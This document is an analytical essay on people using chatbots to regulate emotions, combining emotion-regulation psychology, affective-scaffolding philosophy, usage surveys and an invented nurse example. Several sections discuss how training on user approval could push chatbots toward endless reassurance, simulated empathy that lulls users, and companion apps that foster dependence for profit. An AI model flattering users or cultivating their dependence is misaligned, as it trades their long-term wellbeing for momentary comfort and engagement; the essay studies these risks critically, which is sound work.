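# Aligning AI with user wellbeing when people use chatbots to regulate their emotions

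## How chatbots became part of emotion regulation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Companies built them mainly for tasks such as finding information, writing, coding and planning, but many people also talk to them after a quarrel or a bad day, to calm down or to feel understood. A smaller group of products, companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, was designed to simulate a friend or partner. Researchers now study how this use affects people over weeks and months, and how developers could train chatbots so that the comfort they give also benefits the rest of a person's life. This training problem is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human interests.

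### Regulating emotion, alone and with others

Psychologists call what these users are doing "emotion regulation". *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) uses the term for anything people do that affects which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they feel and show them. This includes prolonging a good mood as well as ending a bad one, and ranges from deliberate acts, such as changing an upsetting subject, to nearly automatic ones, such as hiding disappointment at a poor present.

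On this account, an emotion unfolds in a sequence. Something happens, and the person notices part of it, judges what it means for her, and reacts. The trigger can be an event or just a thought. *I'd been like freaking out the whole night*, a study of junior doctors, gives the examples of a pager going off on a night shift and the idea that it might. Gross's process model identifies five points at which a person can intervene in the sequence. The example of a frightening film, from *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, illustrates all five. Someone who scares easily can pick a comedy instead (situation selection). If she watches the horror film anyway, she can turn on the lights or mute the sound (situation modification), close her eyes at the worst moment (attentional deployment), or remind herself that it is only a film (cognitive change, which psychologists often call reappraisal).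 If she still gets scared, she can take deep breaths or force a smile (response modulation).

Gross did not assume that emotion regulation is either good or bad. Reducing distress lets medical staff do their work, but the same technique can help a soldier stop empathizing with the people he kills. So we can't conclude that a chatbot has done someone good just because it calmed her.

Gross's 1998 definition also covered only the regulation of one's own emotions, and he thought that attempts to change other people's involve different motives and processes. By 2020 he was using the term more widely. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, speak of influencing emotions "in ourselves or others". Zaki and Williams (2013), in *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, had already set out a framework for how people regulate emotion through contact with someone else. They distinguish cases by whose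 emotion the contact is meant to change. When a woman rings a friend after a quarrel, she is trying to change her own emotions, and the friend who consoles her is trying to change another person's.

They also ask whether the relief depends on how the other person responds. In a response-dependent process, the caller feels better because her friend says that anyone would have been hurt, and she would feel worse if he changed the subject. In a response-independent process, his answer matters little. Putting the quarrel into words may show her what she is really angry about, even if he barely responds. One phone call can involve both processes. People also differ in how readily they turn to others when something emotional happens and in how well they think it works, and Williams, Morelli and colleagues (2018) separate the two in *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*.

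In an invented example, a patient dies near the end of a nurse's night shift at a hospital. When she gets home at eight in the morning, her partner and friends are at work, so she opens the chatbot she uses for meal plans and emails and types out what happened. Some of the relief she feels is response-independent, and she might have got it from writing in a diary. The rest depends on the chatbot's reply, which arrives within seconds and warmly reassures her that she did what she could. A few years ago, she would have needed another person for that reassurance. Zaki and Williams were writing about people, and whether a program's reply helps in the same way as a friend's is an empirical question. Philosophers would call the chatbot affective scaffolding, meaning something outside a person that she uses to shape and steady her feelings.

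### How common the practice is

The best British figure comes from a survey that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran before a month-long trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so most of these users did it occasionally. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, and products made for companionship for 5%. Heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have used it this way, and each extra year of age lowered the odds by about 2%. All the respondents had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI, which may have raised the numbers somewhat.

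Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for emotional or social purposes vary with the survey question. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one in ten of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 reported using chatbots for emotional support. The share was twice as high among adults under 30, according to a chart from that survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Only 4% of adults reported using chatbots for companionship, according to The Next Web's (2026) coverage of the same research. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) asked a broader question about emotional or social use and found a share of 27% among adult internet users.

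The estimates also differ partly because some are shares of all adults and others are shares of chatbot users. About half of US adults (51%) do not use chatbots, so Pew's one in ten adults is roughly one in five chatbot users. That is close to the 25% of users that *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites from a different national survey.

The practice is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Younger children use chatbots in similar ways. According to *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026), most of the US children in a survey by the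 non-profit Common Sense Media said they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

The practice looks rare when measured by conversations rather than people. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for what it calls affective conversations, meaning personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, including interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. These made up 2.9% of the 4.5 million conversations it analysed, with companionship and roleplay together under 0.5%, according to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*. Shi and colleagues give about 3% for both ChatGPT and Claude.

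The two figures are compatible because 3% is a share of conversations and a third is a share of people. Someone who has thirty conversations a month about recipes and spreadsheets and one about her mother would answer "yes" to the survey, even though only about 3% of her logged conversations were emotional. Even so, I would not rely heavily on the 3% to count emotional support.

It includes coaching and dating advice from people who may have been calm, and it probably leaves out users who vented about a boss while asking for help with a work email. A more recent Anthropic analysis, which the University of Michigan describes, found that users asked for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, in about 6% of one million Claude conversations. That does not mean emotional use has doubled, because a request for advice, such as a question about a pension, need not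 involve distress. Health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%) were the largest topics, while relationships made up 12% and personal finance 11%.

### Lonely users and isolated ones

The people behind these numbers may be lonely without being isolated. Isolation means having few contacts, which an outsider can count. Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. A hermit can be isolated and content. The nurse has a partner, colleagues and friends, but may still be lonely at eight in the morning, when nobody within reach knows what the night was like.

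Most of the young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a companion also had a strong in-person friendship. Of all respondents, 33% used AI this way, and around 93% reported at least one such friendship. Even if the remaining 7% or so all used AI as a companion, more than three quarters of companion users must have had a strong friendship offline. Companion users did report more loneliness than other respondents. Gault notes that Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

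### Support that arises during other tasks

Many users don't start out looking for comfort from a chatbot. Shi and colleagues compare the process to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate until one of them mentions something personal. In their examples, a worker who wants help with a tense email complains about the colleague who will receive it, someone drafting an apology reveals guilt about a fight with a partner, and a patient listing questions for the doctor mentions that she is frightened. Without being asked, the chatbot acknowledges the feeling or suggests another way to see the situation, and the user tells it more. The nurse might have begun this way, by asking for help with an email to her ward manager about staffing. The chatbot would have drafted the email and added that the night sounded exhausting, and she would have replied to that remark and forgotten the email.

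Anthropic's data show the same drift. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that in longer conversations, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that. The makers' intentions therefore do little to determine how people use chatbots. Anthropic says it did not design Claude for emotional support. MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, a joint project with OpenAI, says ChatGPT was not designed to replace human relationships, but acknowledges that people may use it that way.

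People drift easily into using chatbots to regulate their emotions because distress often comes when other people are asleep, at work or themselves the cause of it, and because confiding in a friend risks embarrassment or becoming a burden. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found these reasons in Reddit discussions, where users valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and free of judgement, and for asking nothing in return. The researchers acknowledge that people who post on Reddit about their chatbots are not representative of all users, but the reasons probably apply to many others.

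Chatbots may also help people prepare to talk to other people. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young Americans with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression how AI should help in difficult situations. Several wanted to rehearse a hard conversation before having it. One described telling the AI how the other person usually reacts, to plan the wording and, if needed, a way out of the conversation. Shi and colleagues are more worried that one good experience with a chatbot makes a person more likely to choose it over a human next time.

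### From repeated use to the question of training

Suppose the nurse returns to the chatbot after each bad shift. She now relies on it, meaning that she regularly uses it to cope. Reliance is neither good nor bad in itself; people also rely on a sister, a morning run, or their phones. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. Emotional dependence is reliance accompanied by craving, distress when the support is missing, loss of control, or harm to the rest of life. Frequency of use alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. The nurse could write to the chatbot after every hard shift and still not be dependent on it, if she then sleeps and sees her friends at the weekend. She has become dependent if an outage leaves her in a panic or she keeps cancelling plans to continue talking.

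The chatbot's replies to her on those mornings result from its training. A developer first trains a language model on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, after which it can continue a conversation in almost any way. People, or another AI, then compare several of its replies to the same message and mark the best one. The developer uses these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well a reply would score, and adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly. Kirk and colleagues point out that the judgements typically come from brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the finished product over the long term.

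Someone judging the reply to the nurse could see that it was kind and well put, but not whether, three months later, she was sleeping better and telling her partner about the ward, or had stopped telling him anything. Her case raises the questions of when a chatbot that reliably makes her feel better is also good for her, and how a developer could train it to be good for her when she would approve of its replies either way.

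## When an outside support for feeling helps and when it harms

The theory of affective scaffolding grew out of a debate about thinking. In 2010 the philosopher Kim Sterelny described the human mind as scaffolded, meaning that people build things into their surroundings that support their thinking, such as calendars, maps and written language. He took the model from biology. A beaver's dam changes the river where the beaver lives, which in turn affects how the beaver and its offspring behave. In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger applied the idea to feelings. People arrange their surroundings to bring on, strengthen or dampen a feeling when they put on music, eat comfort food, take Prozac or go out with friends. Much of this is habit, as when a driver switches on the radio with the engine without thinking about their mood.

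### How supports differ

Sterelny compared supports by how much a person trusts them, how closely they fit her, and whether she uses them alone or with others. Trusting a support for thinking, such as a map, means expecting it to be right, whereas trusting a support for feeling, such as a song, means expecting it to cheer her up. Colombetti and Krueger place supports on a scale of this emotional trust. An occasional holiday is low on the scale, and a playlist someone relies on for every workout is higher. At the top are addictions, things people use regularly and consider indispensable for a certain feeling. Colombetti and Krueger admit that the line between ordinary trust and addiction is fuzzy.

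A chatbot comforts people by telling them things, so they have to trust it both to calm them and to be right. When it assures the nurse that she did what she could for her patient, part of her relief comes from believing it. But the chatbot was not on the ward and has only her account to go on. She could come to trust it more than anything else to calm her, even if it was never a good judge of what happened.

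A support comes to fit a person better with use. A professional musician spends years adapting her body to an instrument, and in a bad week she may turn to it instead of a tranquilliser or a friend. The pianist Cristina Ortiz told an interviewer that it would be her death if somebody took her piano away. Trust and fit also reinforce each other, because people use a support more when they trust it, and frequent use makes it suit them better. They may notice how much they rely on it only when it is missing. In a French study of handbags, one woman compared leaving hers at home to losing a limb.

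People support one another's feelings in the same ways. Most of us know which relative to ring for reassurance and which friend to ring for a laugh, and old friends share jokes that would mean nothing to anyone else. This support begins in infancy. When a mother stops responding and holds her face still, her baby becomes distressed and tries to soothe itself, then recovers once she responds again. Babies of clinically depressed mothers, who get less response from their mothers' faces and voices, protest less when this happens and respond less to faces and voices in general. Colombetti and Krueger conclude that these babies have learned to expect little from faces and look for stimulation elsewhere. Inherited temperament might explain some of the difference, but if their conclusion is right, one support can change how well a person can use other supports.

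Sterelny also thought that people should be warier of resources that pass between one sender and one receiver than of public ones with a record of reliability. Chatbots fit neither description neatly, because hundreds of millions of people use the same few systems but each conversation is private. If a friend told the nurse something foolish over dinner, someone else at the table might object, but nobody else reads what the chatbot tells her.

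### Whether the support is part of the feeling

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that an outside support can be part of the mind. Their standard example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), is an imagined man named Otto, who writes down what he would otherwise forget and consults his notebook as readily as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook should count as part of Otto's memory because it does the job of memory. In the nurse's case, the modest claim is that her calm depends on the exchange with the chatbot, while the stronger claim is that the exchange is part of her calm, along with her slower breathing and her thoughts. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in *Introduction*, their opening essay for a collection on harmful scaffolding, treat the stronger claim as the radical version of the view.

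Critics reply that something can cause a mental state without being part of it. Colombetti and Krueger doubt that anyone will settle this, because each side starts from different intuitions about what a mind is, and they don't rely on the stronger claim that outside supports are part of mental states. Sterelny treated cases like Otto's, in which a single person uses a support that they trust highly and have tailored closely to themselves, as an extreme within a wider range of ways people use outside supports.

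The modest claim is enough for judging benefit and harm. If a company's update makes the chatbot curt and the nurse can no longer settle after a shift, she is worse off whether the chatbot was a cause of her calm or a part of it. On the stronger claim, the company's act would be more serious because the update would have altered her mind directly. That is a reason to take more care with updates, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot was good for her.

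### What is unusual about a chatbot

Most of the objects in this literature, such as teddy bears, engagement rings and photo albums, are passive. They can steady a person, but they can't reply. A chatbot is more like a friend in this respect, because it answers, asks questions and offers opinions. Companion apps such as Replika also message users first.

A chatbot also adapts to its user, but she controls only part of how it does so. She can give a Replika a name and a personality, and it will remember that she hates broccoli and works late. But she can't change the training that determines how it responds when she is upset, whereas a musician who wants a different sound can practise or change her strings.

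The company can also change the chatbot after she has come to rely on it. Human friends change too, but no third party can alter them overnight. In early 2023, Replika's maker switched off erotic roleplay, and chatbots that had been affectionate suddenly became distant. Users described grief, and one compared the change to a partner being lobotomized. The company later let existing customers return to the earlier version.

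Comfort from a chatbot also seems to work best when the user forgets that it feels nothing. Someone who has just lost her job wants sympathy, and a list of ways to save on groceries would leave her feeling worse. A ring doesn't need to appear to care, but a chatbot that keeps reminding people it feels nothing may comfort them less. One that lets them forget comes close to deceiving them. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argued at a panel reported in Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026) that empathy as a design feature lulls users into thinking the chatbot understands them.

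Fictionalists reply that talking to a chatbot is a game of make-believe, like following a character in a film or a video game. Users can play it without telling themselves that they are pretending. The nurse who types "thanks, you're right" would say, if asked, that she knows nobody is there. The philosopher Tom Roberts, whose view Neuroscience News reports, compares chatbots to loveable fictional characters. He thinks this explains why people confide in them but have few qualms about switching them off or wiping their memory. The Replika users who mourned in 2023 are a problem for the second half of that explanation. Perhaps they were grieving as readers do when a favourite character dies, although, unlike most readers, they had been telling the character about their day.

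Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that fictionalism offers insight into these conversations but deny that it resolves the ethical worries, including dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. They seem right about most of these, though users who really are pretending are not deluded. Such users can still become dependent on a conversation they know to be make-believe. The fiction also affects their lives in a way that a novel's usually does not. For example, the nurse might take the chatbot's advice and confront her real ward manager.

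### Supports that serve someone else

Early examples of scaffolding were nearly all helpful. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett argue that the same abilities that let people benefit from outside supports also leave them open to exploitation. They define scaffolding neutrally, as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task, and they count feeling and motivation as cognitive. Scaffolding is benign if the change serves the interests of the person attempting the task. It is hostile if the change undermines her interests and, by doing so, serves someone else's. A slide rule that reminds its owner of a cruel maths teacher might spoil his mood, but it would be merely unhelpful rather than hostile because nobody gains from the effect.

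Both labels are relative to a task. In Timms and Spurrett's main example, a casino, a gambler may be there for fun and willing to lose some money, so her losses alone don't show that the casino has harmed her. They look at her repeated decision whether to go on betting. Her interests and the casino's can conflict over that decision, because when she stops, she stops losing money and the casino stops making money from her.

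Casinos put a lot of work into that decision. In the 1980s they gave players punch cards that earned rewards. They now record every bet, the speed of play, the timing of breaks and what each player eats and drinks. In 2005 Harrah's planned a system to estimate how much a player could lose and still keep playing. Shortly before she reached her predicted "pain point", a "Luck Ambassador" would arrive with vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credits directly to the machine.

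Electronic slot machines also mislead players about their odds. On an old mechanical machine, a patient player could get some idea of the odds by watching the reels. On an electronic one, a random number generator picks the result and the reels are animated afterwards. A 1984 patent says it is important that the machine seem to offer better odds than it does. Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding "deep" when it does a significant part of the user's mental work. These reels do part of the player's estimating, and they skew the estimate in the casino's favour. A chatbot that tells the nurse whether she was to blame for a death is also doing some of her thinking for her, which may or may not serve her interests.

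Sterelny doubted that manipulation of this kind would be common outside high-stakes dealings between individuals. To mislead one passenger, someone would have to alter maps all over an underground system, and the author of a malicious phrasebook could not know who would use it or when. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino doesn't need to pick out a victim, because it controls the whole building and tracks everyone inside, and that phone apps achieve similar control without a building. Their reply fits chatbots well, because the conversation is one-to-one, the user describes her own weak points, and the company can keep the record.

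Giving users what they ask for is also a weak defence for a company. In *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies*, Spurrett suggests that the cigarette may be the most successful affective technology ever made. Manufacturers bred, cured and treated tobacco until the smoke was mild and the nicotine arrived quickly and in predictable amounts. A smoker gets the feeling she wants almost every time, but smoking still harms her overall interests.

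Even so, a support's being hostile does not mean that anyone has done wrong. *Away from Home*, a paper on sports crowds, points out that footballers often praise the hostile atmosphere that visiting teams face, while tennis players find such treatment hurtful and disrespectful. The reason may be that the players differ in what they think they have agreed to, and someone who opens a chatbot after a bad night has not agreed to a contest with its maker.

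### Whether chatbot "friends" are hostile

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, bring this charge against chatbots that people use as friends. LLM stands for large language model. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A chatbot "friend" is a scaffold, which shapes how its user deals with the rest of the world as well as with the chatbot.
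2. It damages her overall interests, because she becomes addictively dependent, loses social and moral skills, and loses the motivation to seek human company.
3. It serves the interests of the company that built and refined it, which profits from people's social difficulties.
4. So the chatbot is a hostile scaffold.

There is little reason to dispute that chatbots are scaffolds, but the claims about harm need more work, starting with dependency. Ortiz depends on her piano and would be distraught without it, but it would be odd to conclude that the piano is bad for her. Dependency counts against chatbots only if it harms the rest of the user's life. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a good deal between a companion app and a general-purpose assistant.

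*Evaluating Hidden Costs of Technological Change* describes a plausible way for people to lose skills. When a technology displaces a support that helped people acquire an ability, those who already have the ability come to rely on the technology for tasks they could once do alone, and others miss the chance to acquire it. Friendship is a support of this kind. A friend who listens to the nurse on Tuesday may need her to listen on Friday, and might think she is being unfair to her manager. By dealing with that, people learn to take turns, apologise and put up with disagreement. They don't have to do any of this with a chatbot. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites research in which 63% of respondents said that AI companions had reduced their loneliness or anxiety, but it also warns that endlessly agreeable support may limit exposure to real disagreement.

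However, this mechanism applies only if the chatbot replaces a friend. A diary offers no disagreement either, but people don't generally worry that keeping one will make them forget how to apologise. Several of Liu and Ishfaq's interviewees wanted to use chatbots to rehearse hard conversations. For people like them, a chatbot might build the skill that Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne expect it to erode.

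People can lose the motivation to confide in others even if they still know how. The nurse may know how to tell her partner about a bad night but not feel the need by the time he gets home. If loneliness prompts people to seek company, something that relieves the feeling without providing company could remove that prompt. The opposite is also possible, since someone who is too upset to face anyone at eight in the morning may be glad to see a friend at six in the evening, once she has calmed down. Finding out which effect is larger requires empirical research.

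The last part of Timms and Spurrett's definition is that the company gains by undermining the user's interests, as a casino gains when a player stays longer than she meant to. Véliz allows that training chatbots to seem empathetic may be a smart business decision, since it boosts engagement, but profit alone doesn't meet this condition. Therapists and piano makers also earn money from people who want to feel better. How closely a chatbot company fits the definition depends on how it makes money. If it sells advertising, an extra hour of conversation gives it more time to show adverts. If it charges a flat monthly fee, the extra hour uses computing power and brings in nothing, although the company still profits from a customer who feels unable to cancel.

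Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne have a good case against a companion app that earns more the longer people stay and makes it painful to leave. Their case is weaker against a general assistant that someone consults after a hard shift. According to Kirk and colleagues' survey, most emotional use in Britain involves general assistants. The companies behind these assistants also want customers to return, so they differ from companion apps in degree.

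Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, objects on different grounds, arguing that relationships with chatbots that mimic friendship in a certain way are bad in themselves, whatever their consequences. Friends care about each other for the other's sake, and in her view a chatbot can neither give such care nor receive it. This objection would apply even to a chatbot "friend" that left its user happier, more skilled and surrounded by people. It has less force against the nurse's use of her chatbot, which she treats as a useful thing to type to. For people who do think of a chatbot as a friend, we would still need to know how bad the imitation is compared with, say, a month of sleepless nights.

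### The defence from grief

The most developed defence of emotional bonds with chatbots concerns chatbots modelled on people who have died. After Roman Mazurenko died suddenly in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, who later launched Replika, built a chatbot so that she could keep talking to him. She trained it partly on thousands of messages they had exchanged. In *Communing with the dead online*, Krueger and Osler argue that such a program can help some people grieve.

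Couples and close friends do many small things together, such as cooking, sharing jokes and sitting on their own sides of the sofa, and a death disrupts these habits. The bereaved may keep glancing at an empty chair or reach across the bed. A chatbot can keep some "habits of intimacy" going, such as telling a particular person about one's day, while the mourner adjusts. This fits a school of thought that says grieving people do well to keep a changed bond with the dead and need not try to cut it.

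The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben worry that mourners will use the chatbot to replace the person who died, which would wrong both the living and the dead. Krueger and Osler answer that chatbots offer only "thin reciprocity", with some give and take but far less than the person provided. They add that users adopt a fictionalist stance and know that the person has not come back.

This reasonably answers the worry about replacement but leaves other problems open. Undark (2024) notes a lack of evidence that these programs help people cope with loss, although some studies suggest that a picture of the dead helps some survivors. *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age* (Fabry and Alfano, 2024) also treats the programs as affective scaffolds and finds both promise and danger in them. *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* warns that they can reduce users' autonomy and proposes treating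 them as medical devices for people with prolonged grief disorder. Krueger and Osler largely set aside the financial motives of the companies involved, so their defence can't rebut the charge of hostility, which depends on who gains.

It also doesn't apply easily to the nurse. Mazurenko could no longer answer Kuyda's messages, so a chatbot that imitated him couldn't displace conversations with him, though it may have affected her relationships with living people. The nurse's partner will be home in the evening, so her chatbot could replace a conversation the couple would otherwise have.

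### Four questions to ask of any support

The casino, the grieving friend and the baby with the unresponsive mother suggest what to look at when judging a support. A support can build up or wear down what a person can do without it. It can affect how much she gets from everything else that steadies her. She may or may not be able to change it or give it up, and someone else may have shaped it for their own purposes. That gives four questions:

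- What does it do to her own capacities?
- What does it do to her other supports?
- What does it do to her power to revise it or leave it?
- Whose interests shape it?

They are not a scoring system. An insulin pump does nothing for its user's ability to manage without it, but she would be foolish to give it up for that reason. A person's interests also depend partly on what wellbeing is, which philosophers dispute. For hard cases, Timms and Spurrett suggest asking instead whether the support helps with the task at hand. The nurse at eight in the morning has at least two tasks. She wants to calm down, and she needs to stop typing and go to bed. A chatbot could do very well at calming her down but badly at getting her to bed.

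A morning when her phone is dead would show what she can do without the chatbot. Suppose that over three months it has often helped her separate what she could have prevented from what she could not. The support has left her with a skill if she now does this herself on the drive home, but not if she lies awake going over the night until she can get back online, even though each conversation calmed her just as well. She also needs to be able to judge her own work. A colleague who was on the ward can tell her whether she missed something, but she may be less inclined to ask if a chatbot always says she did her best.

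The effect on her other supports depends on what she tells her partner in the evening. Having already put the night into words, she may find it easier to talk to him about it. Or she may say that work was fine because she doesn't want to tell the story twice. After a few months of that, without either of them intending it, he would know less about her work, and she would have reason to think the chatbot understood it better than he did.

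How easily the nurse can leave the chatbot depends partly on its settings. She has more control if she can ask it to be blunter, delete what it remembers, or move her conversations to another service, and less if the company can change its manner without telling her. But people also need occasions to stop, as the casino shows. Gamblers used to carry only as much cash as they were willing to lose, so running out prompted them to think again. Spurrett describes how casinos removed such cues by letting players draw on several bank accounts at a kiosk and order dinner from the machine. A friend on the phone gets tired or has to collect the children, while the chatbot is as ready to talk at half past nine as it was at eight. Unless its maker has trained it to suggest sleep, the nurse has to decide for herself when to stop, at the time she is least able to.

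She is least able to judge whose interests shape the replies. She can see the price of her subscription and whether the app shows adverts. She can find out whether she copes without the app, and her partner can tell her if she has stopped talking to him. But neither of them can see whether the company counts a ninety-minute conversation after a night shift as a success or a warning sign.

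## How a chatbot's reply changes a mood

Suppose the nurse first writes that her patient was fine at four and dead by six, and that she keeps thinking she missed something. The chatbot can answer in at least four ways. It can validate the feeling by telling her that anyone would be shaken. It can reinterpret the event by pointing out that she is judging what she saw at four by what she learned at six. It can distract her, perhaps by asking about the holiday she mentioned last week. Or it can advise her to ask the doctor on shift what happened. In Gross's process model, reinterpretation is a form of cognitive change and distraction is a form of attentional deployment. Following the advice would change her situation. Validation has no obvious place in the model, since it mostly leaves her view of the event unchanged and helps her feel less alone.

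In practice, replies usually combine these elements. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, users described getting practical advice, reassurance, and help putting jumbled thoughts into clear words. Liu and Ishfaq note that people also move between venting, reflection and problem-solving. The mix matters because the elements have different effects, and the reply that feels best at the time may do little to relieve the distress. Most of the evidence for this comes from conversations between people.

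### Relief and recovery

People tell others about 80 to 95% of their emotional episodes, good or bad, usually soon afterwards and often several times. The psychologist Bernard Rimé calls this the social sharing of emotion. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews evidence that talking about a bad feeling doesn't get rid of it, although most people believe it does. For example, researchers found that episodes people had talked about still affected them about as much as episodes they had kept secret.

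Nils and Rimé explain that a negative emotion arises when an event clashes with what someone wanted or expected. Telling the story brings back both the memory and the original judgement of the event, which produces the same emotion again. The feeling subsides only when the person changes something that sustains it. The nurse might come to see the night differently, or revise a belief that the event contradicted, such as the belief that careful nurses don't lose patients. Nils and Rimé call this recovery. Distress also makes people want closeness, and a listener who comforts them meets that need and brings relief. People easily mistake this relief for recovery, but on Rimé's account it wears off within hours, and then they want to talk again.

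Nils and Rimé tested the theory with 89 pairs of friends, couples and siblings. One member of each pair watched a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the other for five to ten minutes. The researchers had told some listeners to be sympathetic and others to stay neutral, and had told some in each group to also offer a more hopeful way to see the film. These listeners mentioned, for instance, that such pictures had contributed to tougher laws on sex tourism and to the closure of the cattle markets shown.

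People who heard the hopeful interpretation were less upset straight afterwards (6.2 against 7.1 on a ten-point scale) and when they watched the film again two days later (5.7 against 7.1). People with sympathetic listeners were at first more upset than people with neutral ones (7.0 against 6.2), although they also felt closer to the listener and less lonely. These effects had disappeared two days later, but people who had received sympathy still tended to rate the conversation as more helpful.

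That experiment was small, its participants averaged about twenty years old, and a film about strangers is probably easier to reinterpret than one's own mistake. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) used people's own troubles and written replies like a chatbot's. They asked 115 people, mostly students, to write for fifteen minutes about the most stressful event in their current lives. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and the other half about consequences, challenges and opportunities. Some then saw a reply, supposedly from another participant. In one version, this participant had been through something similar and understood. Another version expressed admiration for how the writer had handled the situation and added that they would know better how to deal with it next time.

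Among people who had written about their emotions, the second reply reduced distress. People liked the sympathetic reply, but it did no better than no reply at all. Batenburg and Das had predicted that these writers would benefit most from sympathy. Each reply was worded the same for everyone, so it could not mention anything the writer had said, which probably weakened the sympathetic reply more. A chatbot can refer to the patient, the ward and the two hours between four and six, so its sympathy might work better than this experiment suggests.

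A listener can also offer both sympathy and reinterpretation, and in Nils and Rimé's experiment their benefits appeared to add up without interfering with each other. Timing is difficult, though, because people who have just been through something upsetting tend to stand by their first view of it and don't feel ready to change it, according to *Psychosocial consequences of sharing emotions*. Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019) add in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* that listeners assume people want sympathy even when experimenters have varied what they need. Listeners may also have a social reason to comfort. In an analysis of more than 8,000 Twitter users that the review describes, those who offered reassurance gained followers, while the reverse was true of those who tried to change how others saw things. Training on users' approval could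 likewise push a chatbot toward reassurance.

Letting users choose the kind of reply may not solve this. Tsai, Cherng and Liao (2026) built Moodie, a chatbot that lets people troubled by the fear of missing out switch between comforting and practical replies. One person in their preliminary survey preferred comfort when overwhelmed and suggestions when calmer, which fits Rimé's account. But when 21 people used either Moodie or plain GPT-4o for a week, most of the Moodie users preferred comfort, and the Moodie group's fear of missing out fell no further than the GPT-4o group's. Both groups also reported blaming themselves less and dwelling less on their troubles, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway.

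A reinterpretation also has to fit the facts. Nils and Rimé's listeners could point to real changes in the law, but the chatbot does not know whether the nurse missed something. If it tells her that nobody could have saved the patient and a hospital review later finds otherwise, she may feel worse than before. The point about hindsight is safer because, even if she did miss a sign at four, she did not yet know what would happen at six.

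### When talking keeps distress going

Most people talk about an upsetting event less as the weeks pass. In a study that Rimé and colleagues describe, however, more than half of a group of women were still talking about a distressing episode three and six months after first sharing it. How much a woman had already talked about the episode predicted how much she would talk about it later, and the coefficient rose from 0.34 over the first three months to 0.61 over the next three. How far she had recovered hardly predicted it, which counts against the explanation that the worst events simply take longest to talk through. The pattern fits a loop in which talking revives the feeling and the feeling prompts more talking. It doesn't prove that talking delayed recovery, because women who talk a lot about everything would produce a similar pattern.

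Rimé and colleagues blame co-rumination, in which two people go over problems and bad feelings at length. People who co-ruminate tend to have close friendships and feel well supported, but they also tend to have more symptoms of depression. These are correlations, and people who are already depressed may have more problems to talk about. The kind of talk also seems to matter. In one study of girls, those who brooded together had more symptoms of depression, while those who reflected on their problems together had fewer.

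Repeated reassurance-seeking is a narrower loop, in which someone keeps asking the same question, such as whether a death was her fault. The answer calms her, but the doubt returns, and she asks again because asking worked last time. Therapists who treat health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder often try to break this loop because the answers leave the person no better at living with the doubt.

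Friends tend to interrupt both loops. By the fifth telling, a friend may change the subject or say it is time to let it go. That can hurt, but it may also be the person's first new view of the event all week. A chatbot can respond to the fifth telling as patiently as the first, and if it keeps no memory between conversations, it has no record of what the person said in earlier ones.

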